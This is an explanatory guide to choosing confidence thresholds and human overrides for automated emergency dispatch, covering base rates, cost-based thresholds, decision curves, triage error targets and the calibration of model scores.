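# Setting confidence thresholds and human overrides for automated dispatch

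## What a dispatch gate decides and how it can be wrong

Automated dispatch uses software to decide, or help a person decide, whether to send an ambulance, police officers, a repair crew, an aircraft or a drone to a possible incident. The process starts with a signal, such as an emergency call, a gunshot detector's alert or an odd sensor reading. A model estimates how likely the signal is to reflect a real event, and a rule called the dispatch gate turns that estimate into an action. Any gate that works from uncertain evidence will sometimes send help when nothing is wrong and sometimes fail to send it to a real emergency. The person who sets the gate chooses, knowingly or not, how often each error happens.

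### The parts of a gate

The score is the model's estimate of the probability that a real event is happening. If the estimates are accurate, about 30 of every 100 cases scored at 30% are real. The score doesn't measure how bad the event would be. A fire in a waste bin and a fire in a warehouse can both score 90%, so the dispatch decision has to account separately for the harm each could do.

The threshold is the probability above which the gate sends a response. With a threshold of 20%, the gate sends a crew to a case that scores 30% but not to one that scores 10%. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of outcome is, which the next section covers.

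Many gates also use a report from an observer, a person with evidence about the event: a caller, a spotter, a camera reviewer or a call-taker. Observers can disagree. Police1's trade article *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* describes a caller who told 911 that an angry man was in the street waving a gun. Patrol cars set off at speed. A police pilot watching through a drone at 400 feet then reported that the man had a cellphone in his right hand and nothing in the other.

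The gate can send, hold, or check first. A check is a smaller step before the full response goes out, perhaps a phone call back or a review of camera footage. Any of these can be followed by a stand-down, which cancels an alert or recalls a response already on its way. The Dallas officers partly stood down when they switched off their lights and sirens and approached more slowly. Stand-downs are routine. In KPAX's *The first responder to your next 911 call in Billings*, Justin Jagers, who manages dispatch for Yellowstone County, Montana, says about 30% of dispatched calls are cancelled before responders arrive. Some of those emergencies may have been real but ended before anyone got there, so the 30% is not an error rate.

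### Four outcomes and three rates

A dispatch decision has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the event is real and whether a response goes out. The gate exists to send a response when the event is real. It can be wrong by sending no response to a real event, which is a miss, or false negative, or by sending a response when there is no real event, which is a false alarm, or false positive. The fourth outcome, sending no response when nothing is wrong, is by far the most common and the least noticed.

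Suppose a gate handles 10,000 cases, 1% of them real, and, for simplicity, that every alert leads to a response. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Gate sends | Gate holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 85 | 15 (misses) | 100 |
| No event | 297 (false alarms) | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 382 | 9,618 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model flags, here 85 of 100 (85%). Specificity is the share of non-events that it does not flag, here 9,603 of 9,900 (97%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real events, here 85 of 382 (22%).

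People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value because both have the same 85 cases in the numerator. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model caught, which a vendor can measure on a prepared set of recordings. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be real events, which is what a crew will find on arrival. A crew that hears "85%" and expects an emergency on 85 of every 100 runs will find one on 22.

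Overall accuracy is misleading here because a gate that never dispatched anyone would score 99%. The gate in the table scores lower, at 97%, with 9,688 of 10,000 cases right.

### Why rare events make most alerts false

The model in the table is a fairly good one, and still nearly four alerts in five are false. The cause is the base rate, the share of all cases that are real. With 99 non-events for each real event, an error rate of 3% among the non-events produces far more alerts than a success rate of 85% among the real ones. Written out:

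positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, the positive predictive value is 0.0085 ÷ (0.0085 + 0.0297), or 22%. With the same model but a different base rate, 76% of alerts are real if 10% of cases are real, and fewer than 3% are if one case in a thousand is real. So a positive predictive value from one city, season or type of call does not apply to another where the event is rarer, even if the software is identical.

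The formula also shows that when events are rare, raising specificity does more to increase the share of alerts that are real than raising sensitivity does. Perfect sensitivity, with specificity still at 97%, would raise that share only from 22% to 25%. To make half the alerts real at 85% sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

All of this assumes an agreed definition of a case. In a call centre, a case is naturally a call, but the definition is less obvious for a sensor. A sensor that takes a reading every minute produces 1,440 a day. If each reading counts as a case, a specificity of 97% means about 43 false alerts a day from a single quiet site. Anyone comparing two products on specificity should first find out what each supplier counted as a case.

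A gate with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. If a miss does far more harm than a wasted trip, 22% may be very good. Positive predictive value is also an average over all alerts. If the scores are well calibrated, a case that barely clears the threshold is less likely to be real than the average alert, and a case far above it is more likely.

### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

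Each of the 10,000 cases has a score from 0 to 100. The great majority are non-events, and most of these score low, though a few score high. The real events are far fewer and tend to score high, but some have low scores, and the two groups overlap in the middle of the range. The gate sends a crew to every case that scores above the threshold.

Lowering the threshold catches more real events but causes many more false alarms, while raising it reduces false alarms but misses more real events. No threshold eliminates both errors as long as the scores for real events and non-events overlap. Reducing both requires better evidence to separate the scores: a sharper sensor, a second sensor of a different kind, an observer's report, or a check. The first three rows below show one invented model at three thresholds, and the last row shows what better evidence might do.

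| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 95% | 90% | 5 | 990 | 9% |
| Original threshold | 85% | 97% | 15 | 297 | 22% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 99% | 40 | 99 | 38% |
| Better evidence | 95% | 99% | 5 | 99 | 49% |

The lower threshold catches ten more real events than the original but also produces 693 more false alarms. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed event does compared with a false alarm, which no measure of the model's quality can determine.

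### How far dispatch is automated at the end of 2026

AI has become common in emergency call centres, mostly for tasks other than dispatching responders. In December 2026, *Survey* (Carey, 2026) reported that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure combines centres that use AI every day with those only evaluating it, so the share in actual use must be lower unless every centre counted has moved past trials. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. Intrado (2026), which sells 911 technology, claims that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, but this figure counts people rather than centres, so the two figures don't show a trend.

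Transcription and translation tools inform a dispatch decision but don't make it. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes centres as gradually adopting AI to support their staff's decisions. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). Mistakes at this stage can still spread, and Cottrell and Hsiung warn in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave of public safety* that a poorly trained call-taker who works with AI triage or transcription may put bad data into systems the whole agency relies on.

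Non-emergency call handling goes further because the software talks to the public. The 911 manager in Norfolk, Virginia, says AI handles more than 40% of calls to the city's non-emergency line (WTKR, *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*). Police1 reports that a product called Hyper has answered non-emergency calls for the San Diego County sheriff's office since March 2026 and now takes up to 20% of them. It does not answer 911 calls. "We are not trying to make Hyper a dispatcher," said Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the communications centre, though some of his dispatchers had worried that they would need the software's permission to send a deputy.

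Hyper makes one choice that resembles a gate's. The software can move a call to the emergency queue when the caller appears to be describing something urgent, such as a burglary in progress, and it also hands the call to a 911 operator when it cannot determine how to help. A miss leaves a caller in danger on the non-emergency line. Some software also handles emergency calls directly. A fact sheet from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, describes a system in Orleans Parish, Louisiana, that triages 911 calls from near a known crash when all the staff are busy.

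The systems that come closest to triggering a response on their own mostly send drones. Tom's Hardware's *Flock drones with cameras deployed as first responders in some US cities* describes drones from the company Flock that launch automatically from rooftop docks after a 911 call, a licence-plate reader notification or a gunshot-detection alert. In a two-month pilot in Fort Worth, Texas, a drone went to 162 emergency calls, arriving in 112 seconds on average and before any other unit 76 times. In 11 cases, about 7%, the authorities cleared the call without sending officers. The drone is itself a response, but it also helps the authorities decide whether to send a more expensive one.

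A drone can fly itself even when a person decides whether to launch it. Fernández reports in *Called 911?* that New York police drones fly themselves to selected priority calls, including gunshot-detector alerts, but this does not establish who or what selects the calls. Tom's Hardware does not state whether a person approves each of Flock's launches. In Dallas, police pilots watch the incoming calls and decide which ones merit a drone. Under the system proposed in Billings, a dispatcher would click on a call and the drone would then find its own way. Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country*, counts more than 1,000 US public safety agencies that held the necessary federal aviation waivers by February 2026. These agencies are permitted to launch such a programme, but the count does not show how many have done so.

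A person still usually makes the decision to dispatch crews and officers. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, a police chief in California, describes a model little changed since the 1980s, in which a human answers the call, sets its priority and dispatches an officer. He writes that a future with a fully artificial dispatcher "is not here yet". Intrado, a vendor, goes further, holding that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources or close an incident without explicit human authorization. This is one company's position and doesn't establish what dispatch centers do in practice.

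Software that alerts a dispatcher still needs a threshold for showing the alert, even when the dispatcher makes the final decision. In the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial, for example, a model raised alerts during emergency calls and dispatchers decided what to do. Below the threshold, the dispatcher sees no alert and so has nothing to overrule.

### One crew and three sites

The calculations from here on use an invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. One crew covers three sites, 10, 50 and 150 kilometres from its base. Sensors monitor each site, and a model turns their readings into a score. Sometimes a person at the site can also report what they see.

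| Distance to site | Response cost (C) | Benefit of response (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 480 | 8,000 |
| 50 km | 800 | 6,400 |
| 150 km | 1,600 | 3,200 |

Both columns use the same unit, which could be dollars or any other common measure of loss. C is everything the service gives up by sending the crew, whether or not the event is real. In this example, C is a fixed 400 plus 8 for each kilometre of distance. B is the loss that the crew prevents when the event is real. B shrinks with distance because more of the damage happens before the crew arrives, and much of it has happened by the time the crew has driven 150 kilometres.

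B is the gross benefit, before subtracting C. Anyone who enters a net benefit for B will subtract the response cost twice and hold the crew back too often. The 1,600 for C includes fuel, wages and an allowance for what might go wrong at the other two sites, which have no cover while the crew is on the road to the farthest one.

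## Setting the threshold from the costs of each outcome

The right threshold depends on two quantities from the example, the cost of responding, C, and the benefit of responding, B. Most mistakes come from what people count as C and B.

### Deriving the rule

Take a case with score p, and let D be the damage that a real event does if nobody comes. The four outcomes then carry these losses:

| | Real event | No event |
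|---|---|---|
| Gate sends | D − B + C | C |
| Gate holds | D | 0 |

If the gate sends, the service pays C for certain, and with probability p it also suffers the damage that the crew arrives too late to prevent, D − B. The expected loss is C + p(D − B). If the gate holds, the expected loss is pD. Sending is the better choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

pB > C, or p > C/B

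The threshold depends on how much damage a crew would prevent, not on the total damage D, so a service doesn't need to estimate D.

At the 10 km site, the threshold is 480 ÷ 8,000, or 6%. Sending a crew costs 480 and prevents an average loss of 800 when the case scores 10%. When the case scores 3%, it prevents an average loss of only 240, so the gate should hold the dispatch.

A threshold this low can look wrong to a dispatcher. The gate should send a crew to a case that scores 10%, even though the odds are nine to one that the crew will find nothing. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point about banks, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also notes that standard learning algorithms implicitly use a threshold of 50%. A gate left at that default treats reaching a real event as worth only two runs.

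The rule assumes that the scores are calibrated, that the service cares about its average loss over many cases, and that a run costs the same whether or not the event is real. The last assumption often fails for police. Armed officers who arrive at the home of someone who has done nothing can cause harm that would not occur at a real emergency. If that extra harm is H, the threshold becomes (C + H)/(B + H). With H at 1,000, the threshold at the 10 km site rises from 6% to 16%.

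### The same rule in machine learning and weather forecasting

Elkan gives a general formula for any yes-or-no decision with four costs. In dispatch terms, it compares two differences. The first is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct hold, and the second is how much worse a miss is than a correct dispatch:

threshold = (false alarm − correct hold) ÷ [(false alarm − correct hold) + (miss − correct dispatch)]

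With the losses in the table above, the first difference is C. The second is D − (D − B + C), which is B − C. The threshold is therefore C ÷ (C + (B − C)), or C/B again.

The formula works only if each mistake costs more than the correct decision it replaces. In dispatch, that means C must be above zero and B must be larger than C. If B is smaller than C, sending a crew costs more than it can save, and the gate should withhold dispatch even when the event is certain.

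Weather forecasters reached the same rule in a different way. Their cost-loss model dates from the early twentieth century and describes someone who can either pay C to protect against bad weather or risk a loss L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the threshold by considering only days with the same forecast probability q of bad weather. On those days, protecting costs C and doing nothing costs qL on average, so protecting is cheaper when q exceeds C/L. Protection in this model prevents the whole loss, so L corresponds to B.

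Richardson also collects ratios from studies of real decisions: 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft. A 6% threshold is within the range of these ratios.

His results also give a reason to distrust a supplier's default setting. He measured the value of a single yes-or-no rain forecast, made five days ahead, to users with different ratios. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value, because they would have done as well by always protecting or never protecting. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users because each could act at their own threshold. A dispatch product that shows only "alert" or "no alert" at a level its supplier chose has the same limitation as the yes-or-no forecast.

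### Why C/(C + B) is wrong

A correct dispatch has a cost, because the crew still has to drive out. Many people who set a threshold for the first time leave this cost out and write C/(C + B), which assumes that a false alarm costs C, a miss costs B and a correct decision costs nothing.

At the 150 km site, where C is 1,600 and B is 3,200, the faulty formula gives a threshold of 33% instead of the correct 50%. Suppose 100 cases come in, each scoring 40%. Under the faulty threshold, crews go to all of them, and 40 turn out to be real. The 100 runs cost 160,000 and prevent losses of 128,000, so the service ends up 32,000 worse off than if it had sent no crews. The faulty accounts show a gain of 32,000 because they include the cost of the 60 empty runs but omit the 64,000 spent on the other 40.

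The error always lowers the threshold, so the gate sends crews too often. It hardly matters when C is much smaller than B. At the 10 km site, for example, the faulty formula gives 5.7% instead of 6%. The error grows as C approaches B. If they were equal, a run could at best break even, and only if the event were certain, yet the faulty formula would set the threshold at 50%.

Elkan traces this kind of mistake to measuring costs from different starting points. His example is a well-known German credit dataset that came with a table of costs. Lending to someone who defaults costs 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. Elkan checks the table by comparing two groups of four customers. In the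 first group, one customer repays a loan, one defaults, and two are refused, one of whom would have repaid. The bank earns 1 and loses 5, a net change of −4. In the second group, all four borrow and repay, so the bank earns 4. The bank is therefore 8 better off with the second group, but the costs in the table give a difference of only 6.

Elkan recommends counting benefits instead of costs and measuring them all from the position before the decision. From that position, a correct dispatch is worth B − C, a false alarm −C, and holding 0.

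The usual formula for the threshold is C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN is the cost of a false negative. It is correct if C_FN is net of the response cost. At the 150 km site, a miss forgoes a benefit of 3,200 but saves the 1,600 cost of a run, so its net cost is 1,600 and the threshold is 1,600/(1,600 + 1,600), or 50%.

The formula also works without adjustment when a correct alarm has no downside. Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017) use it for crash-warning systems in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*. They suggest that an unnoticed collision might be ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. A correct warning light has almost no downside, but a correct dispatch can keep a crew on the road for hours.

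### Where the costs come from

A service can find much of C in its accounts, as fuel, wages and vehicle wear. The crew's absence from other work doesn't appear there and needs a separate estimate. B is harder to estimate because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a crew. Comparing similar incidents where crews arrived early or late gives a rough figure, but crews may reach the worst incidents fastest, which would make a quick response look less useful than it is.

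B also varies from case to case, which can move the threshold a long way. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest one costs it $20, approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 4%. A fire service that uses the same threshold for waste bins and warehouses ignores this kind of difference.

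Where its accounts don't give the costs, a service can ask people who know the work. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor deciding when to take a biopsy for prostate cancer. The doctor wouldn't do more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, so the threshold is 10%. A dispatch supervisor can similarly say how many runs they would send to a site to reach one real event. The figures for the example's 10 km site imply about 17.

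The wording of the question affects the threshold. Doing ten biopsies to find one cancer means doing nine unnecessary ones, so Vickers and colleagues read a 10% threshold as treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Someone who hears "ten" and enters it as the number of false alarms worth one miss will get 1/11 instead of 1/10, which is the C/(C + B) error in another form.

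*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to talk to clinical experts and patient groups, to expect a range of answers, and to choose the threshold before testing a model's usefulness. For dispatch, the equivalent of consulting patients is consulting the public, including people who might have officers at their door for no reason.

A third method is to work out the value of C/B that current practice implies. Suppose a service already uses the lowest of the three thresholds in the invented 10,000-case table. Compared with the original threshold, it sends crews to 703 more cases, of which 10 are real. The service therefore accepts about 69 false alarms for each extra real event, which makes sense only if C/B is below 1.4%. If the supervisors say that a real event is worth 20 runs, either that estimate or the threshold must be wrong.

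This calculation has to use only the extra cases, not the 9% average over all alerts at the lower threshold. The resulting trade-off describes only the service's current practice, which may come from an unchanged default or a fear of blame after one bad miss. The same calculation for the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial would give the trade-off in its alerts, but it wouldn't show that anyone had chosen it.

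C/B does not depend on how often the event occurs, so the base rate is a poor starting point for the threshold. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* nonetheless tests thresholds from 5% to 20%, partly because 5% is above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%. If a response uses few resources and prevents a terrible loss, the threshold can be lower than the base rate, and sending a response to every case may then be hard to improve on.

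### When people agree only on a range

People who disagree about B may still agree on what to do. Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to check this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It measures each option by its net benefit, the number of real events it catches minus a penalty for false alarms. The penalty per false alarm is the odds at the threshold, which in dispatch terms is C/(B − C). At a threshold of 6% the odds are 6 to 94, so each false alarm cancels about 0.064 of a real event. As a share of all cases:

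net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × odds at the threshold

For the original setting in the 10,000-case table, 85 real events minus 297 × 0.064 leaves 66, which is as good as catching 66 real events with no false alarms. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of C/B.

| Net benefit per 10,000 cases | C/B = 1% | C/B = 6% | C/B = 10% | C/B = 15% |
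|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 85 | 32 | −15 | −80 |
| Original threshold | 82 | 66 | 52 | 33 |
| Higher threshold | 59 | 54 | 49 | 43 |
| Send to every case | 0 | −532 | −1,000 | −1,647 |
| Never send | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original setting is the best of these for any C/B between about 1.4% and 11%. A supervisor who puts the ratio at 2% and a finance officer who puts it at 10% should therefore choose the same setting, even though they disagree by a factor of five about the value of a real event.

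A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. For a model that produces scores, each point on the curve uses the corresponding threshold as the cut-off. In a hypothetical biopsy example from Vickers and colleagues, a model has a higher net benefit than either testing everyone or testing nobody unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. They consider thresholds that low implausible for an invasive and painful procedure, and they stop the graph at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before a biopsy. People have to choose these limits themselves. If the plausible range is so wide that the lines cross within it, they will have to settle more of their disagreement before the curve can help.

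### Fixing an error rate instead of a price

Some fields set a limit on each kind of error instead of assigning it a price. Trauma care is the best-known example. Under-triage means that a seriously injured patient doesn't get the full trauma response, and over-triage means that a patient without serious injuries does. The usual targets, from the American College of Surgeons' Committee on Trauma, are under-triage below 5% and over-triage below 35%. The limit on under-triage is stricter because it is judged to do more harm. The College revised its standards for trauma centres, *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), in July 2025, so anyone borrowing these figures should check them against the revised edition first.

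A committee can agree on a 5% target without putting a value on a life, and outsiders can check whether a hospital meets it. But the target can be hard to meet. Some hospitals have reported under-triage of nearly 30%, and others have reported over-triage as high as 71%.

A dispatch service that copies the targets must also decide whether the 35% is the share of non-events that get a response or the share of responses that go to non-events. The first would require a specificity of 65%, and the second a positive predictive value of 65%. With 100 real events in 10,000 cases and 95 of them caught, the first definition allows 3,465 false alarms and the second allows 51. The lower threshold in the invented table produces 990 false alarms, which is well within the first limit but far above the second.

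Aircraft inspectors use a similar target, setting their equipment to detect a crack of a critical size with 90% probability, at a 95% confidence level. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, report that the basis for these numbers is arbitrary. They argue that setting a detection threshold this way, without fully analyzing the decisions that follow, may make the test less useful than it could be.

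The main weakness of a fixed miss rate is that the number of false alarms needed to achieve it varies from site to site without anyone noticing. Moving from the original threshold to the lower one cuts misses from 15% to 5%, but adds 69 false alarms for each extra real event detected. At the 10 km site, that would be worthwhile only if B were about 34,000, more than four times the 8,000 in the example. With a sharper sensor, reaching the same 5% might add very few false alarms. A limit on misses can still make sense as a promise to the public or a guard against an unnoticed decline in service. The people who set it should calculate how many false alarms it adds per extra event detected at each site, and be ready to defend that figure.

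### Whether lives and fuel can share a scale

The C/B rule requires C and B to be in the same unit. Many people object that a life is not worth some number of litres of diesel, so a formula that divides one by the other is wrong whatever numbers are used. The objection has some merit, because a single figure can hide who bears the loss, and a precise-looking ratio can make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

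The usual reply is that every threshold implies a value for the loss a crew prevents, whether or not anyone states it. At a threshold of 6%, cases that only just qualify take about 17 runs to reach one real event, and cases that would take 18 get no crew. Whoever set the threshold has decided that preventing the loss is worth 17 runs but not 18. Even a rule of always sending a crew implies such a value, and a service with one crew can't follow it when two calls arrive together.

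The comparison often has lives on both sides, not just lives against fuel, because much of the downside of a run is the chance that someone else will need the crew while it is away. Vickers and colleagues give a medical example in which C and B are both measured in harm to patients, not money. A drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a serious side effect, and the two harms are equally bad. The drug is worth taking for anyone whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%.

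Some losses differ in kind, and their numerical values have to be set by judgement. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply the cost-loss model to ordering an evacuation before a hurricane. They accept that the loss includes human suffering, but say it must still have a numerical value, at least in principle, before anyone can measure what a forecast is worth.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) makes such costs explicit for kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, which go by default to patients in waiting-list order. Some kidneys are so hard to place that they spoil before anyone accepts them. Offering these out of order can save them but is unfair to the patients passed over. The researchers assign a cost of 1 to the possible loss of a usable kidney and a cost of β, which they vary, to needless queue-jumping.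 A kidney stays in the normal order if its chance of being accepted within 100 offers is at least 1/(1 + β).

For their main results they set β at 0.5, which makes saving a kidney count twice as much as keeping to the list and puts the threshold at two-thirds. Among kidneys of better predicted quality, their most accurate model then identified 67% of the hard-to-place ones and needlessly diverted 14% of the others. Someone who thinks queue-jumping is as bad as losing a kidney can set β at 1, which lowers the threshold to one-half, and see how the results change.

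The reply to the objection shows that a service has to set some price, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is the right one or that researchers should choose it. It does give the service a reason to publish its figure. Residents near the 150 km site can more easily dispute the claim that a crew would prevent only 3,200 of damage there than a threshold of 50%.

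## Making the score fit to carry a threshold

At the 10 km site, a 6% threshold makes sense only if about 6 in every 100 cases that score 6% are real. Suppose the model is overconfident, and only 3% of the cases it scores at 10% are real. The gate sends a crew to each one, at a cost of 480, and prevents an average loss of 240. The service therefore loses on the average run, even though C and B are correct. If the scores are too low, the gate doesn't send crews to cases that are worth the trip.

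### Why a good ranking is not enough

Suppliers often describe a model by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten wouldn't change it, but a gate with a 6% threshold would then exclude every case that used to score below 60%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that AUC measures how a model would perform if its scores were ideally calibrated, not how it performs with the scores it has. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a model that gives every case the base rate is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing where to send a crew.

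Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer image classifier of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The paper attributes this overconfidence to training, which can still reduce the error measure by making the network more confident once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.

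Language models can have the same fault. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked several models for the probability that patients in written cases needed emergency care. In the main test the AUCs were between 0.95 and 0.99, yet most of the models were poorly calibrated. The test had only 64 emergencies, or about four distinct ones, because each case had 16 variants.

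A service with a poorly calibrated score can choose its threshold by trial. It tests each possible cut-off on past cases with known outcomes and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. Yamin and colleagues recommend this for hospitals with a modest sample of reviewed cases. It works as long as the ranking stays informative and the relation between scores and outcomes doesn't drift. But for dispatch, every change in C or B requires a new search, whereas a calibrated score works with any threshold.

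Flores and colleagues note that a gate with one fixed threshold only needs each score to fall on the same side of the threshold as the true probability, so the scores don't have to be calibrated everywhere. The crew in the invented example has thresholds of 6%, 12.5% and 50% at its three sites, so its scores have to be calibrated over most of that range.

### Reading a reliability table

A reliability table groups past cases by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of cases that turned out to be real. The table below uses the 10,000 invented cases from earlier, all now at the 10 km site.

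| Score | Cases | Average score | Real events | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6% | 8,915 | 0.3% | 5 | 0.06% |
| 6% to 10% | 703 | 7% | 10 | 1.4% |
| 10% to 60% | 223 | 40% | 25 | 11% |
| Over 60% | 159 | 76% | 60 | 38% |

The ranking is good, because the share of real events rises from each row to the next. But the scores are far too high. They add up to about 286 expected real events, and there were 100. At a 6% threshold, the second row produces the largest net loss, because the gate sends 703 crews for that row at a cost of about 337,000 and prevents losses of 80,000.

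A single summary number can hide this. Expected calibration error, the main measure Guo and colleagues use, averages the gap between score and outcome over all cases. Here it is only about 1.9 percentage points because nearly nine in ten cases are non-events with scores close to zero, but the largest gap in any one row is 38 points. Anyone buying a model should ask for the whole table, with the number of cases in each row, and look first at the rows around the threshold.

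When events are rare, those rows contain few cases. A service needs about 540 cases scoring near 6%, all with known outcomes, to estimate their true rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If one case in 50 scores near 6%, that means collecting 27,000 cases. If a row contains only 70 cases and one was a real event, the observed share is again 1.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 8%, so the service couldn't tell whether to dispatch. Outcomes are also missing for many cases where nobody went.

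### Repairing the scores

The usual repairs convert the model's scores into better ones without changing the model. All of them need cases that the supplier did not use for training and whose outcomes are known. Those cases should also come from the conditions in which the gate will work, since Guo and colleagues assume that the training, repair and test data share one distribution.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. It multiplies the log-odds of the score, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by one number, which stretches or squeezes the scores, and adds the other, which moves them all up or down. Because it estimates only two numbers, it can use cases from the whole range to correct scores near a threshold where there are few cases. Those corrections will be wrong if the true relation has a different shape.

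Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits a staircase, choosing the position and height of each step to match the outcomes as closely as possible. This flexibility requires more data, and where real events are scarce, one extra event can move a step noticeably. The steps also give many cases the same repaired score. If a service replaced the scores in the table with the four observed shares, every case in the top group would score 38%, and the gate would never send a crew to the 150 km site, even for the case with the highest original score.

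Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their image and document classification datasets. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it doesn't change classification accuracy. For a yes-or-no event, however, a score of 50% stays at 50%, and a temperature above 1 pulls every other score towards it. With a temperature of 2, the 76% in the table falls to 64%, which helps a little, but the 7% rises to 22%, although only 1.4% of those cases are real. A gate with a low threshold needs a correction that can lower all the scores together.

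### Correcting for a changed base rate

The scores in the table are too high because the model was trained where 5% of cases are real and now works where 1% are. Elkan gives the correction for this. It converts the score to odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. For a case that scores 20%:

- odds from the score: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25
- correction factor: (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 0.192
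- corrected odds: 0.25 × 0.192 = 0.048
- corrected probability: 0.048 ÷ 1.048 = 4.6%

At the 10 km site, the uncorrected score is more than three times the 6% threshold, but the corrected score is below it. Sending a crew would cost 480 and prevent an average loss of about 366, so the gate should hold the dispatch.

The same factor turns the table's 7%, 40% and 76% into 1.4%, 11% and 38%, which match the observed shares. A service that can't alter the scores can get the same decisions by raising the threshold from 6% to 25%. It should make only one of these changes, because making both would apply the correction twice.

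The correction can be much larger. Flores and colleagues note that developers of medical models often deliberately train them on data with more balanced classes than the models will meet in use. If half the training cases were real but only 1% of live cases are, a score of 90% corresponds to an 8.3% chance that the case is real, and a score of 80% to a 3.9% chance. Anyone setting a gate therefore has to find out the base rate in the training data and whether the supplier has already adjusted for it.

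As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) sets out from Bayes' theorem, the correction assumes that real events and non-events each produce the same kinds of evidence as before, and that only their proportions change. If a new site has machinery that sets off the sensor, non-events there look different, and no adjustment for the base rate will repair the scores. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) tested the correction on simulated data where the assumption held. Uncorrected scores were visibly miscalibrated, while corrected scores were almost perfectly calibrated, even when the researchers had to estimate the change in base rates.

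Estimating the new base rate is the hard part in a live service, which may not know it for months. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses how to estimate it after deployment, and warns that classifiers often give overconfident probabilities that need calibrating. Until it has enough outcomes, a cautious service can try a low and a high guess for the base rate and see which decisions change.

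### Checking each site, season, language and sensor

Errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 cases each score 10% and 100 are real, so the score looks perfect in the overall table. Of the 500 summer cases, 20 were real (4%), and of the 500 winter cases, 80 were real (16%). At the 10 km site, the gate sends crews to all the summer cases and loses 80,000 on them. At the 50 km site, where the threshold is 12.5%, it holds every winter case, although sending a crew would have been worthwhile.

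The same can happen with any difference that changes the evidence or the base rate. A replacement microphone may pick up more traffic noise. A model that works from call transcripts may score emergencies too low when callers speak a language that the transcription software handles badly. The system would then unintentionally send fewer crews to those callers.

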